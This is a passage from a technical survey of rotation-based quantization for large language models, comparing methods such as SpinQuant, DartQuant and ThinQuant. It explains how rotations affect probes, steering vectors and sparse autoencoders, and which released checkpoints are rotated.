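Liu and colleagues also report a gain of 16.2 points on Mistral-7B, which they cite as the largest improvement over random rotations. The baseline for this figure is probably a mistake, because the two Mistral scores they list for random Hadamard matrices with online rotations, 52.7% and 52.4%, are identical to those for learned rotations without online ones.

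### Objectives that do not need the whole network

Training through the quantized network requires repeated forward and backward passes. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DartQuant*, avoid this by recording activations once and then looking for a rotation that gives them a distribution that is easy to round. They minimize what they call the Whip loss,

Σ exp(−|x'_i|)

over the rotated coordinates x'_i. The function is steepest near zero, so it pushes small coordinates outward. Because a rotation keeps the vector's length fixed, the large coordinates have to shrink in return. For the vector (2, 0, 0, 0) the loss is 3.14, and for (1, 1, 1, 1), which has the same length, it is 1.47.

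Shao and colleagues also considered two more familiar measures of spread. Variance doesn't work, because a rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged. Optimizing kurtosis is slow, because activations are already close to a normal distribution after a Hadamard rotation. They also replaced the Cayley update with an optimizer that adjusts an unconstrained matrix Z. QR decomposition splits Z into an orthogonal and a triangular factor, and the orthogonal factor is the rotation. This makes it possible to learn rotations for a 70-billion-parameter model in about three hours on a single consumer graphics card.

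They also object that end-to-end training overfits to the calibration text. A 4-bit Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 45.1 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, when calibrated on WikiText-2, but 38.2 when calibrated on the Penn Treebank itself, close to the unquantized model's 37.9. Llama-2-13B calibrated on the Penn Treebank even had a lower perplexity on that corpus after quantization than before, 49.1 against 50.9. The rotation doesn't change the full-precision model's outputs, so training must have changed the rounding errors in a way that happens to help on this text. On the other two corpora, the choice of calibration text changed perplexity by only about 0.1.

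*OptRot* (Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman, 2025) learns rotations without data by minimizing the sum of the fourth powers of all rotated weights, a smooth proxy for the largest weight. The paper bases this objective on QuIP's incoherence bounds, in which GPTQ's error grows with the square of the largest weight. It reports better results than SpinQuant and fixed Hadamard matrices when only the weights are quantized. The method is competitive with SpinQuant with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, but does worse when activations also have 4 bits. R1 determines both the rotated activations XR1 and the rotated weights R1ᵀW, and the rotation that best flattens the weights may not flatten the activations.

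Makni, Lucas and Mazumder (2026), in *ThinQuant*, apply a fourth-power penalty to activations. For a rotated vector with mean m, it is

Σ (x'_i − m)⁴

The penalty subtracts the mean because the method's activation rounding has a zero-point, so a shift common to all coordinates adds no rounding error. For a vector consisting of a single spike, the penalty is zero when the rotation sends the spike to the direction (1, 1, …, 1). SignRot, described in the previous section, reaches the same arrangement at W_down by flipping signs.

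Makni and colleagues also use very few vectors. They draw 8,192 random directions, note which recorded activation extends furthest along each, and keep the activations that do so most often. In Llama-3-8B, one vector, presumably a massive activation, extended furthest along 88% of the directions. For R1 they keep two vectors per layer plus one, or 65 for this model. The penalty depends only on what R1 does to the space spanned by these 65 vectors, so the algorithm optimizes a 4096 by 65 matrix and fills in the rest of R1 with a random Hadamard rotation.

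They compared the three activation-based methods at 4-bit weights, activations and cache, using GPTQ for the weights. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2.

| Model | 16 bits | SpinQuant | DartQuant | ThinQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 6.12 | 6.33 | 6.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.88 | 5.35 | 5.51 | 5.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.32 | 3.85 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.14 | 7.67 | 8.22 | 7.91 |
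| Llama-3-70B | 2.86 | 5.05 | 7.55 | 5.63 |

SpinQuant has the best result in every row, but it also learned its rotations on WikiText-2. On C4, a collection of web pages, ThinQuant has a slightly lower perplexity for Llama-2-7B (8.41 against 8.49), while SpinQuant keeps its lead on Llama-3-70B (9.71 against 10.34). The methods differ much more in compute time. For Llama-3-70B, SpinQuant needed 16.7 GPU hours, DartQuant 111 minutes and ThinQuant 12 minutes. ThinQuant also handled Llama-3.1-405B on one GPU in about two hours. Combined with an improved variant of GPTQ, it gave the 405B model a perplexity of 2.97, compared with 3.48 for QuaRot and 1.44 at 16 bits.

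The ranking of SpinQuant and DartQuant is not settled. Gim and colleagues found DartQuant ahead on all three of their models. They measured its perplexity on Llama-3-70B at 4.93, while Makni and colleagues measured 7.55. Calibration and rounding settings evidently matter as much as the choice of objective.

### Rotations without gradients

Xiao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier Smoothing with Closed-Form Rotations for W4A4 Large Language Model Quantization*, argue that the straight-through gradient used to train SpinQuant is unreliable. When a value crosses the boundary between two rounding levels, its rounded version jumps, and the gradient usually jumps too. The standard convergence proofs for Cayley updates don't apply, because they assume a gradient that changes smoothly. Xiao and colleagues also prove that if the error of the straight-through gradient never falls below some minimum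 size, and the true gradient doesn't cancel it, the rotation keeps moving as long as the learning rate stays away from zero. When they trained SpinQuant on Llama-2-7B for ten times the usual number of iterations, its loss and gradient kept oscillating.

SpinQuant's learning rate falls to zero, however, so its rotation does stop changing. It is unclear whether the final rotation is a good one. The table above is evidence against a serious problem on Llama-2-7B, since very different starting matrices led to the same accuracy.

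Their alternative, SingleQuant, uses a formula to compute the rotation from recorded activations. It uses Givens rotations, which change two coordinates of a vector and leave the others alone. Rotating a pair (a, b) to an angle of 45 degrees makes both coordinates equal to √((a² + b²)/2), so (3, 4) becomes about (3.54, 3.54). SingleQuant applies this rotation to the largest outlier and the smallest value. A further series of Givens rotations maps a vector to one of the same length with evenly spaced coordinates, and a Hadamard matrix mixes the result. To reduce the computation needed to apply the full matrix, Xiao and colleagues build it from two smaller ones, each 64 by 64 for a width of 4096.

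On Llama-2-7B with round-to-nearest weights, Xiao and colleagues report a perplexity of 6.12 for SingleQuant and 6.14 for SpinQuant, which reaches 5.96 with GPTQ. On Llama-3-70B, they report a large advantage for SingleQuant, with a perplexity of 4.71 against SpinQuant's 7.58 with round-to-nearest and 6.21 with GPTQ. But Liu and colleagues report that SpinQuant reaches 4.1 on the same model with round-to-nearest and 5.5 with GPTQ. The two groups disagree on whether GPTQ helps SpinQuant on this model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of using gradients to learn rotations.

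### How far learning moves the basis

*ReSpinQuant* reports that the coordinates defined by a learned R1 stay close to those of the initial Hadamard matrix. Its rotations start as Hadamard matrices and are trained for 100 Cayley steps, as in SpinQuant. In layers 2 and 16 of Llama-3-8B, the cosine similarity between the trained matrix and its starting point remained high throughout training.

Two orthogonal d by d matrices with cosine similarity c are √(2d(1 − c)) apart in Frobenius norm. With d = 4096, two unrelated rotations are about 90 apart, while two with a similarity of 0.99 are about 9 apart. A learned rotation that close to its Hadamard starting point still mixes all the old coordinates into every new one, in nearly equal amounts.

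The measurement used separate rotations for each block, not SpinQuant's shared R1. These block-wise rotations were trained at ten times SpinQuant's learning rate because they did not converge at the lower rate. A shared R1 receives gradients from all layers at once, so it might move more or less than the block-wise rotations did.

If P reorders coordinates and flips signs, R1P has exactly the same rounding error as R1 under symmetric round-to-nearest with one scale per token and per weight column. Every good rotation is therefore one of 2^d · d! equally good ones spread over the whole space of rotations. Good rotations probably lie near almost any starting point, which would also explain why random orthogonal starts do as well as Hadamard ones after training. A learned rotation's closeness to its Hadamard initialization therefore doesn't show that the best rotation is near that matrix in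 particular.

### A different rotation for every block

The shared R1 is a compromise between all the layers. *ReSpinQuant* gives every attention block and every MLP its own rotation and fuses it into the neighbouring weights. This increases the number of trained values for Llama-3-8B from 17.3 million to 1.09 billion. As in *SliceGPT*, the skip connection then has to convert from the coordinates before a block, R_in, to those after it, R_out, by multiplying the stream by

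T = R_inᵀ R_out

Since both matrices stay near the same Hadamard matrix, T is close to the identity. *ReSpinQuant* therefore takes a singular value decomposition of T − I and keeps the 32 directions in which the two bases differ most. The skip connection rotates the stream within this 32-dimensional subspace and leaves the rest unchanged.

Although the correction T is close to the identity, leaving it out raises the perplexity of Llama-3-8B from 12.52 to 20.03 when weights and activations are quantized to 3 bits. With the 32-dimensional version of T, the perplexity is 13.09.

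The next table compares WikiText-2 perplexities from the same paper. It includes OSTQuant and FlatQuant, which learns a separate invertible transform for each layer.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, 4 bits | Llama-3-8B, 4 bits | Llama-3-8B, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuaRot | 6.12 | 7.82 | 98.04 |
| SpinQuant | 5.98 | 7.50 | 15.07 |
| OSTQuant | 5.95 | 7.42 | 14.29 |
| FlatQuant | 6.08 | 7.73 | 133.52 |
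| ReSpinQuant | 5.74 | 7.24 | 13.09 |

FlatQuant ran without its usual learned clipping of large values, so its results here are probably worse than they would be with clipping. At 4 bits, ReSpinQuant's task accuracy on Llama-3-8B is only slightly higher than SpinQuant's (64.65% against 64.53%). Learning the rotation matters far more at 3 bits, where QuaRot's fixed rotation fails.

With layer-wise rotations, the residual stream no longer has one basis. With the full conversion matrix T, each layer would still have a definite rotation, and vectors from two layers could be compared after converting between them. The 32-dimensional approximation of T, which retains about 74% of the size of the correction T − I on Llama-2-7B, makes an exact conversion impossible. An early block's output passes through many approximate conversions before a late block reads it, while the block just before the late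 one writes directly in the correct coordinates. The stream is then a sum of parts in slightly different coordinates, and no single matrix converts it back exactly. The approximation also makes the model compute a slightly different function from the original, even before rounding.

### Transforms that also stretch

Inside a linear layer, any invertible matrix A can take the place of the rotation,

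XW = (XA)(A⁻¹W)

so A can stretch and shear as well as rotate. An invertible n by n matrix has n² free parameters, about twice as many as a rotation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TwinQuant*, use both kinds. They split each weight matrix into a product of two thin matrices and a remainder, W = UV + E, and quantize all three. Between U and V they insert an invertible matrix and its inverse, which evens out the sizes of the two factors. The transforms they fuse across RMSNorm remain orthogonal, as R1 has to be.

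FlatQuant applies its transforms to the input of each layer while the model runs. For Llama-3-8B, this takes 198 million multiplications per token, compared with 15 million for SpinQuant's online rotations. Because FlatQuant does not fuse the transforms into the preceding weights, the residual stream can keep its original coordinates.

The distinction matters to anyone who compares internal vectors, because a stretch changes lengths and angles, while a rotation preserves them. For example, doubling the first coordinate and halving the second takes (3, 4) to (6, 2), which increases its length from 5 to about 6.3. The same stretch takes the perpendicular vector (4, −3) to (8, −1.5), which reduces the angle between the two vectors from 90 to about 29 degrees.

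## What a rotation erases, what it preserves, and what rounding adds

Since a rotation leaves all lengths and angles intact, one might think that rotating a model costs an interpretability researcher nothing. The argument has three premises:

1. The rotated model computes the same function as the original.
2. The model's features are directions in the residual stream, not single coordinates.
3. Every direction v in the original stream has an exact counterpart in the rotated one, vR1.

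If all three hold, any finding about the original model carries over to the rotated one. Each of them holds only within limits.

A rotated model and an unrotated one compute the same function before their weights are rounded, but rounding is the reason for rotating them. After rounding to 4 bits, the two models compute different functions, and neither matches the original model's.

The second premise fits most of what researchers call features, but some published findings are about numbered coordinates, such as the 12 outlier dimensions that Macocco and colleagues set to zero in Llama-3-8B's last layer. Zeroing the same-numbered coordinates in a Hadamard-rotated copy would remove about 12/4096, or 0.3%, of a typical vector's energy. Accuracy would hardly change, as when Macocco and colleagues removed random coordinates. The finding still holds for the rotated model, but the 12 directions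 no longer lie along coordinate axes.

The third premise is a mathematical fact, but translating v into vR1 requires R1. Much work doesn't need R1, because a researcher who collects vectors from the rotated model and fits new probes to them automatically gets results in the rotated coordinates. R1 is needed to carry an existing result from one copy of the model to another, for example from the original to a quantized release, or between two releases rotated with different random signs.

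The table sorts a model's internals by what happens to them in a QuaRot-style rotation, before any rounding.

| Quantity | In the rotated model | Needed to get the original back |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths and dot products of residual vectors | Same | Nothing |
| Attention weights and next-token scores | Same | Nothing |
| MLP neuron activations before R4 | Same | Nothing |
| Linear probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders | Re-expressed in new coordinates | R1 |
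| Position of an outlier dimension | Spread over all coordinates | R1 |
| Rows of W_O that belong to one head | Mixed with the rows of other heads | M, R2 and R1 |
| Normalization gains | Merged into the next weight matrices | A reference checkpoint |

### Same numbers, no correction

Any measurement that depends only on lengths and dot products gives the same result in the original and rotated models. For example, token embeddings that were close together remain close. The covariance matrix C of the residual vectors becomes R1ᵀ C R1, which has the same eigenvalues. Principal component analysis therefore finds the same variance in each component, though the components themselves are rotated.

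Reading an intermediate layer through the unembedding, a technique known as the logit lens, also works unchanged. It applies the final normalization and W_U to the residual vector x of an earlier layer to see which tokens the model favours at that point. In the rotated model this gives

N(xR1) · R1ᵀ diag(g) W_U = N(x) diag(g) W_U

which are the original scores. The technique needs no knowledge of R1 because the stored unembedding already contains the correction.

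Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of vectors through their dot products, so it can likewise compare a rotated model with an unrotated one directly. However, it detects rounding damage poorly. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the residual stream at chosen layers of 12 models. Their most damaging setting multiplied perplexity by more than seven million, but the CKA similarity to the original was still 0.916.

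Neuron activations stay the same because R1 cancels before the nonlinearity. A neuron that fires on French text in the original model fires on the same tokens, with the same strength, in the rotated copy. But Ashkboos and colleagues insert the online transform between the nonlinearity and W_down, so software that records "the input to the down-projection" may return the vector after R4, in which each entry combines the activations of thousands of neurons. The rows of the stored W_down are also combinations of the original rows, so finding what a single neuron writes to the stream requires undoing R4.

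### Correcting probes and autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a residual vector. It computes a score x·w + b, where w is a learned direction and b a learned offset. In the rotated model, the probe w' = wR1 gives

x'·w' = (xR1)(wR1)ᵀ = x R1R1ᵀ wᵀ = x·w

with b unchanged. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves the same identity for probes on an autoencoder's output, and adds that it fails for sparse probes, which may use only a few coordinates. A probe that used one old coordinate needs all 4096 new ones, each with a weight of 1/64 or −1/64.

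The choice of penalty and any rescaling matter when training new probes on a rotated model. Rotation doesn't change the usual penalty on the squared length of the weight vector w, so training finds exactly the rotated version of the old probe. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values favours probes with few nonzero weights, so the result depends on the coordinates. The common practice of rescaling each coordinate to unit variance before training also makes the result depend on the coordinates, unless the probe has no penalty.

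A steering vector changes a model's behaviour when added to the residual stream. One simple way to compute a steering vector v is to take the mean residual vector over texts with some property and subtract the mean over texts without it. In a model whose residual stream is rotated by R1, the counterpart of v is vR1. Repeating the computation on the rotated model gives vR1 directly, because the mean of rotated vectors equals the rotation of their mean.

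Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need a little more algebra. An SAE describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, give the standard equations, which in row form are

f = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = f W_dec + b_dec

The vector f contains the feature activations, most of them zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training minimizes |x − x̂|² plus a penalty on the sizes of the features. The dictionary usually has many more features than the stream has coordinates. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 features for a stream of 2304 coordinates.

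To use the same SAE on a rotated stream, one wants the same f and a rotated reconstruction. The encoder therefore has to cancel R1, and the decoder has to apply it:

W_enc' = R1ᵀ W_enc, b_enc' = b_enc

W_dec' = W_dec R1, b_dec' = b_dec R1

Substituting x' = xR1 gives

f' = σ(xR1 R1ᵀ W_enc + b_enc) = f

x̂' = f W_dec R1 + b_dec R1 = x̂R1

so every feature has its old activation on every token, and the reconstruction error |x' − x̂'| equals |x − x̂|. The nonlinearity σ does no harm because it acts on features, not on the coordinates of the stream. Some SAEs subtract b_dec from the input first or divide the input by a single number, and both versions still work.

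The right correction depends on where the SAE was trained. In each layer, Gupte and colleagues use SAEs on the residual stream, the MLP output, and the attention head outputs before W_O. SAEs for the first two need R1. Head outputs use the value coordinates, so an SAE for them needs R2, and also M if it receives the vectors after the online transform.

Training a new SAE on the rotated model avoids the need for R1 but doesn't recover the old features. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) recounts that, even without rotation, SAEs trained on identical data from different random seeds learn substantially different features. Adam, the usual optimizer, would add a further difference because its steps depend on the coordinates. Anyone who has already labelled an SAE's 16,384 features will want to transform that SAE instead, to keep the labels.

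### An uncorrected steering vector

Suppose someone downloads a steering vector made for the original model and adds it, unchanged, to the rotated stream. Nothing crashes, because the vector has the right number of coordinates. The stream becomes xR1 + cv, where c is the steering strength. In the original coordinates this is

(xR1 + cv) R1ᵀ = x + c vR1ᵀ

so the model behaves as if someone had steered the original with vR1ᵀ instead of v.

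In two dimensions, take x = (3, 4), v = (1, 0), c = 1 and R1 = H2. Correct steering would turn x into (4, 4). Adding the unrotated v to the rotated vector (4.95, −0.71) gives (5.95, −0.71), which is (3.71, 4.71) in the original coordinates. Half of the push's squared length has gone into the second coordinate.

With thousands of coordinates, almost none of the perturbation lies along v. The cosine similarity between v and vR1ᵀ is typically around 1/√d, or 0.016 for d = 4096, and is as likely to be negative as positive. The perturbation still has its full intended length, so it disturbs the model as much as a random vector of that size would. Increasing c doesn't help, because making it 64 times larger might bring the component along v to its intended size but would also make the whole perturbation 64 times too long.

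In a quantized model, adding a steering vector made for the unrotated model can also make the rounding coarser at the input of the next block. Many of these vectors have large values in the outlier dimensions, since those coordinates vary most, so adding one unchanged puts spikes back into a stream that was rotated to remove them. The corrected vector vR1 is spread out and doesn't do this.

Failures are harder to notice when removing a direction. To test whether a unit vector v matters, researchers often project it out, replacing x with x − (x·v)v. If the stream has been rotated but v has not, this typically removes only about 1/d of the energy of x, or 0.02%. The model behaves as before, which looks like good evidence that the direction is irrelevant. Before trusting such a null result on a quantized checkpoint, one should check that removing a direction known to matter still has the expected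 effect.

### What disappears from view

Rotation turns an outlier dimension into a direction. If coordinate i was an outlier, its value can be recovered from the rotated vector x' as x_i = x'·r_i, where r_i is row i of R1. With R1, one can easily repeat Macocco and colleagues' ablation by subtracting (x'·r_i) r_i for each of the 12 coordinates. Without R1, a histogram of the coordinates doesn't reveal the dimension, because the heavy tails are gone. Tokens with massive activations are still easy to find, because their residual vectors remain much longer than those of other tokens.

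A narrow rotation hides less than a wide one. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) describes block-diagonal rotations, which apply small Hadamard matrices to separate blocks of, for example, 16 or 32 coordinates. An outlier is spread only within its block, so finding a block with unusually high energy narrows the outlier's original position to 16 or 32 candidates. The heavy tails may also partly survive. In Qwen3-4B, the input to W_down has 9728 coordinates, a width for which QuaRot's code has no Hadamard matrix. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rotated this input in 19 blocks of 512 and still measured an excess kurtosis of 5.86. A full-width Hadamard matrix does exist, and with it the excess kurtosis was −0.10.

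The gains of the normalization layers cannot be recovered from the rotated checkpoint, even if R1 is known. The checkpoint stores R1ᵀ diag(g) W_K, and multiplying by R1 recovers only the product diag(g) W_K. Doubling one gain and halving the matching row of every matrix it multiplies leaves all the products unchanged, so the checkpoint is equally consistent with infinitely many choices of g.

Folding the gains into the weights hardly matters for many purposes, since the model only ever uses their product, but some findings are about the gains themselves. Macocco and colleagues traced part of the prominence of outlier dimensions to large weights in the final normalization layer, and Sweeney looked for coordinates with equal gains. Neither analysis is possible on a rotated checkpoint alone, even for someone who has R1. Comparing weights between the original and rotated checkpoints also requires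 care, because gain folding, unlike the rotation, can change the angle between a neuron's input weights and a feature direction. The original checkpoint stores W_gate, while the rotated one stores the rotated form of diag(g) W_gate.

In a model with 32 heads of width 128, the first 128 rows of the output projection W_O normally belong to the first head, the next 128 to the second, and so on. A researcher can see what one head writes to the residual stream by looking at its block of rows. R2 keeps these blocks separate, but M mixes them, so every stored row of W_O combines rows from all 32 heads, each with weight ±1/√32.

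Setting the first 128 inputs of this W_O to zero therefore removes one particular mixture of all the heads, not the first head alone. The first head can be switched off by intervening on its output before M, where the heads are still separate. M is also a standard Hadamard matrix rather than a random one, so anyone who knows it's there can easily undo it.

Some properties of a head don't depend on any of this. The combined matrix W_V W_O of a single head maps what it reads to what it writes. With the gain folded in, it becomes

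R1ᵀ diag(g) W_V R2 · R2ᵀ W_O R1 = R1ᵀ (diag(g) W_V W_O) R1

R2 cancels, and the result has the same eigenvalues as diag(g) W_V W_O. Researchers use such eigenvalues for purposes such as recognizing heads that copy tokens, and can compute them from a rotated checkpoint after undoing M.

### What rounding adds

Everything so far assumed exact arithmetic. If rounding disturbs a residual vector of the rotated model by ε, the stream holds xR1 + ε, which in the original coordinates is x + εR1ᵀ. Converting back does not change the error's length. *QAM-W* (2026), which presents a weight-compression method, proves the same for the rounding error of weights. Rotation can still change how large ε is and how it relates to the vector.

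Rotating a vector before rounding can preserve a feature that plain rounding erases. On the earlier vector (14, 0.8, −0.6, 0.4), a probe with the direction (0, 1, −1, 1)/√3, which ignores the outlier, has a score of 1.04. Plain 4-bit rounding sets the last three coordinates to zero, so the score is also zero. Rotating with H4, rounding and rotating back gives about (14.46, 0.54, −0.54, 0.54), and the score is 0.93.

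Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested this on real models by measuring two skills that depend on context. Induction means copying the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token, and retrieval means recalling the value paired with a given key. They rounded the residual stream at one layer to 3 bits and recorded how much of the model's original accuracy remained. The table gives medians over four model families and three depths.

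| What happens to the stream | Induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding in the original coordinates | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Random noise as large as that rounding error | 68.1% | 21.9% |
| That rounding error with random signs | 69.5% | 18.8% |
| Rounding in rotated coordinates | 98.0% | 69.4% |

Rounding in the original coordinates does far more harm than noise of the same size because it sets every value within half a step of zero to zero. This removes part of the signal, so the error points systematically against it. Randomizing the error's signs restores most of the induction ability. The same effect appears in SAE features, where rounding lowered activations overall while noise of equal size raised them.

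Rotation makes the rounding error behave more like noise and also makes it smaller. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the inputs of all the linear layers to 4 bits, the error without rotation was 10% to 38% of the signal's energy, depending on the model and the layer. After a full-width rotation it was between 2% and 3%, which matches the estimate of about 2.5% for normally distributed coordinates.

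The error that remains after rotation still removes knowledge, and the first premise fails even for a well-rotated model. With a Hadamard rotation, 4-bit inputs and the best clipping range, three models had a perplexity 6% to 16% above the original. Their accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell by 10% to 17%. Four models each missed 139 to 164 questions they had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 44 to 58 they had previously missed. They mostly lost rare knowledge. Each model lost 43% to 51% of the correct answers that none of the other three gave, while the loss among answers that all of them gave was 6% to 9% in three models and 19% in the fourth.

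These are tests of behaviour. They show that information went missing, but not whether a particular probe or SAE feature still works.

### Do features survive?

Duan measured this directly, without any rotation. The method keeps one SAE fixed and feeds it residual vectors from the original model and from a model with rounded weights, on the same text. For every feature it computes the correlation c between the two series of activations, token by token. A feature counts as surviving if c is above 0.9, as damaged if c is below 0.5, and as degraded in between. If rounding adds independent noise with r times the variance of the feature, then

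c = 1/√(1 + r)

so survival allows noise of up to about 23% of the feature's own variance.

Duan rounded the attention and MLP weights to the nearest level, with one scale per output coordinate, and left activations at full precision. The table covers features active on more than one token in a thousand. Gemma-2-2B had 7,144 such features.

| Weight bits | Surviving, Gemma-2-2B | Damaged, Gemma-2-2B | Surviving, Pythia-70M | Perplexity change, Gemma-2-2B |
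|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 0.0% | 86.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 0.0% | 62.4% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 5.9% | 38.0% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 54.7% | 14.5% | +46.1% |

At 6 bits, perplexity has barely changed, but about half of the features in Gemma-2-2B no longer pass the test. None counts as damaged, and Duan describes those that fail as blurred rather than destroyed. At 4 bits, the setting most relevant to rotation, more than half of the features are damaged.

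Strong features are more likely to survive. In Gemma-2-2B at 6 bits, 92% of the features in the top quarter by peak activation survive, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of small quantized models that lose the definitions of rare words, suggests, but doesn't test, that single blurred features may remain usable while combinations of many of them fail.

These survival percentages depend heavily on the cutoff and even more on the layer. Lowering the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.8 raises survival in Pythia-70M at 6 bits from 62.4% to 80.1%. Two layers earlier in the same model, nearly all features survive at 6 bits and 94.7% do at 5 bits. Rounding errors accumulate with depth, so a survival rate applies only to the layer where it was measured.

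The Gemma results raise a further doubt because the unrounded model predicted text much worse than it normally does. Duan's unrounded Gemma-2-2B has a perplexity of 458.5 on WikiText-2 in the main setup and 46.4 with longer context, while Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 8.73 for the same model on the same collection. A missing beginning-of-text token could explain the gap, since Sathyanarayanan and Xu start every passage with one. The model's features may react differently to rounding when it predicts text this poorly. This poor baseline could also explain why rounding to 7 bits seemed to improve the model.

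The 2025 study by Gupte and colleagues seems more reassuring at first. They pruned GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B by setting the less important half of the weights in the attention and MLP matrices to zero. In the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on the original model explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's activations, compared with 88.3% for an SAE trained on the pruned model. The gap was wider for the MLP output, at 63.1% versus 75.0%.

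The study tested only pruning and leaves quantization to future work. Pruning also keeps the stream's coordinates in place, so the study doesn't address R1. Good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are unchanged, because an SAE may describe the pruned model's vectors well while using features that fire on different tokens than before. *Representational Change* gives an extreme example, a linear autoencoder whose features can be rotated among themselves without changing any reconstruction. Duan also pruned Gemma-2-2B, with a cruder method and removing only 16% of the weights, and only 38.6% of the features survived.

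In Duan's experiments, pruning and rounding damaged largely the same features at similar perplexity, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the two orderings of features by damage. This suggests that a feature's vulnerability depends mainly on how strong it is, and only a little on how the weights change. If that also holds for rounding in rotated coordinates, rotation should have more effect on how many features fail than on which ones do.

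### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published a count of the features that survive in a model that was rotated and then quantized. The experiment would require only Duan's method and a few matrix multiplications.

The obvious experiment is to rotate the model, round it, and transform the SAE with R1 as above. Without the last step, the SAE's feature directions would be essentially random relative to the rotated residual stream. It would detect almost none of its features, and the researcher would wrongly attribute to rounding a failure caused by mismatched coordinates.

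A safer design rounds in rotated coordinates but keeps the stream in the original ones. Write Q for rounding. After gain folding, each matrix W that reads from the stream becomes

R1 Q(R1ᵀ W)

and each matrix that writes to it becomes

Q(W R1) R1ᵀ

These are ordinary full-precision matrices that contain the rounding error of the rotated model, and the original SAE works unchanged on the resulting stream. This also avoids a problem with Gemma 2, for which Google released one of the most widely used collections of SAEs. Gemma 2 normalizes each block's output as well as its input, using a second set of gains for the output. These gains come after the writing matrix and its normalization, and neither can absorb them, so one can't fuse R1 into the model in the usual way.

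A useful experiment would compare four versions of the model, with and without rotation and with and without rounding. The version with rotation alone checks the method and should have a survival rate of 100%. The other runs would repeat Duan's bit widths with several random rotations, at more than one layer, and with a beginning-of-text token. The experiment should include both plain rounding and GPTQ, since most rotated models use GPTQ.

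By a rough estimate, rotation would help only modestly when only the weights are quantized. Duan reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.9805 between the original weights and their 4-bit versions, which corresponds to a squared error of about 3.9%. For rotated weights that are approximately normally distributed, the expected squared error is about 2.5%. Each additional bit divides the squared error by roughly four, so rotation would reduce it about as much as adding a third of a bit. Interpolating in Duan's table suggests that survival at 4 bits in Gemma-2-2B would rise from 12% to perhaps 17%.

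The difference should be much larger when the activations are rounded too. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's measurements, rotation reduced the error in that setting by a factor of 4 to 15, equivalent to one to two extra bits of precision. An unrotated model with 4-bit activations is barely usable, so it is fairer to compare a rotated model at 4 bits with an unrotated one at 6 bits that has similar perplexity. If more features survived in the rotated model, rotation would protect internal structure beyond what perplexity measures. The same design could include Duan's proposed next step, testing whether steering still works after quantization, with vR1 as the steering vector wherever the stream itself is rotated.

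## Which released checkpoints are rotated, and how to recognise one

Using an existing probe or SAE on a quantized model requires knowing whether the model's residual stream is rotated. Some releases have "SpinQuant" or "QuaRot" in their names. Others have no visible sign of rotation, because fusing a rotation changes the values in the weight matrices but not the matrices' names or shapes.

### Meta's SpinQuant models

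In *Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint* (2024), Meta announced 4-bit versions of its 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models, intended for phones. Meta's *Llama 3.2* documentation lists two quantized versions of each size. Meta made one with SpinQuant, using WikiText-2 and GPTQ, and the other by continuing training with simulated rounding. The documentation mentions no rotation for the second version. Both versions use 4-bit weights in groups of 32 and 8-bit activations inside the transformer blocks, and 8-bit weights for the embedding and the output layer.

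The SpinQuant download for the 1B model includes a weight file, consolidated.00.pth, and a settings file, params.json. In *Does SpinQuant implemented R3 when using quantized kv cache?*, a developer, WeiMa01, describes converting these files for ExecuTorch, PyTorch's software for running models on phones. The converted model performed 16 online Hadamard transforms per token, one R4 transform in each layer. It did not perform R3, although WeiMa01 had turned on KV-cache quantization.

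The weight file doesn't need to include R4, because Meta's loading code inserts a standard Hadamard transform, with no random signs, in front of every W_down. R4 is therefore public, but R1 and R2 are not. Meta's announcement and documentation mention no rotation matrices among the files. In the forum thread *Executorch -QNN backend*, a developer answering a question about quantizing the original Llama 3.2 3B for Qualcomm chips wrote that the matrices weren't available "out of box" and that users would have to run the SpinQuant code to get them. Because the question was about the original model, the answer is only indirect evidence about Meta's quantized release. Running the code again would give a good rotation, but not necessarily Meta's, since the result depends on the starting matrix.

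The SpinQuant repository provides a learned rotation matrix for the older Llama-3-8B, and PyTorch's *Building and Running Llama 3 8B Instruct with Qualcomm AI Engine Direct* includes a step for downloading it.

Meta's description of the quantized models as drop-in replacements for the 16-bit ones is fair for prompting, but not for reading residual vectors. Converted copies such as executorch-community's *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-SpinQuant_INT4_EO8-ET* have the same problem, because changing the file format doesn't undo R1.

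### What the tools write down

Developers can quantize models themselves with LLM Compressor, an open-source library that prepares models to run in vLLM, a widely used inference server. Version 0.7 added two kinds of rotation (Red Hat, 2025, *LLM Compressor 0.7.0 release recap*). The SpinQuantModifier fuses R1 and R2 into the weights. The QuIPModifier rotates individual layers and undoes the rotation inside them, so it leaves the residual stream in its original coordinates.

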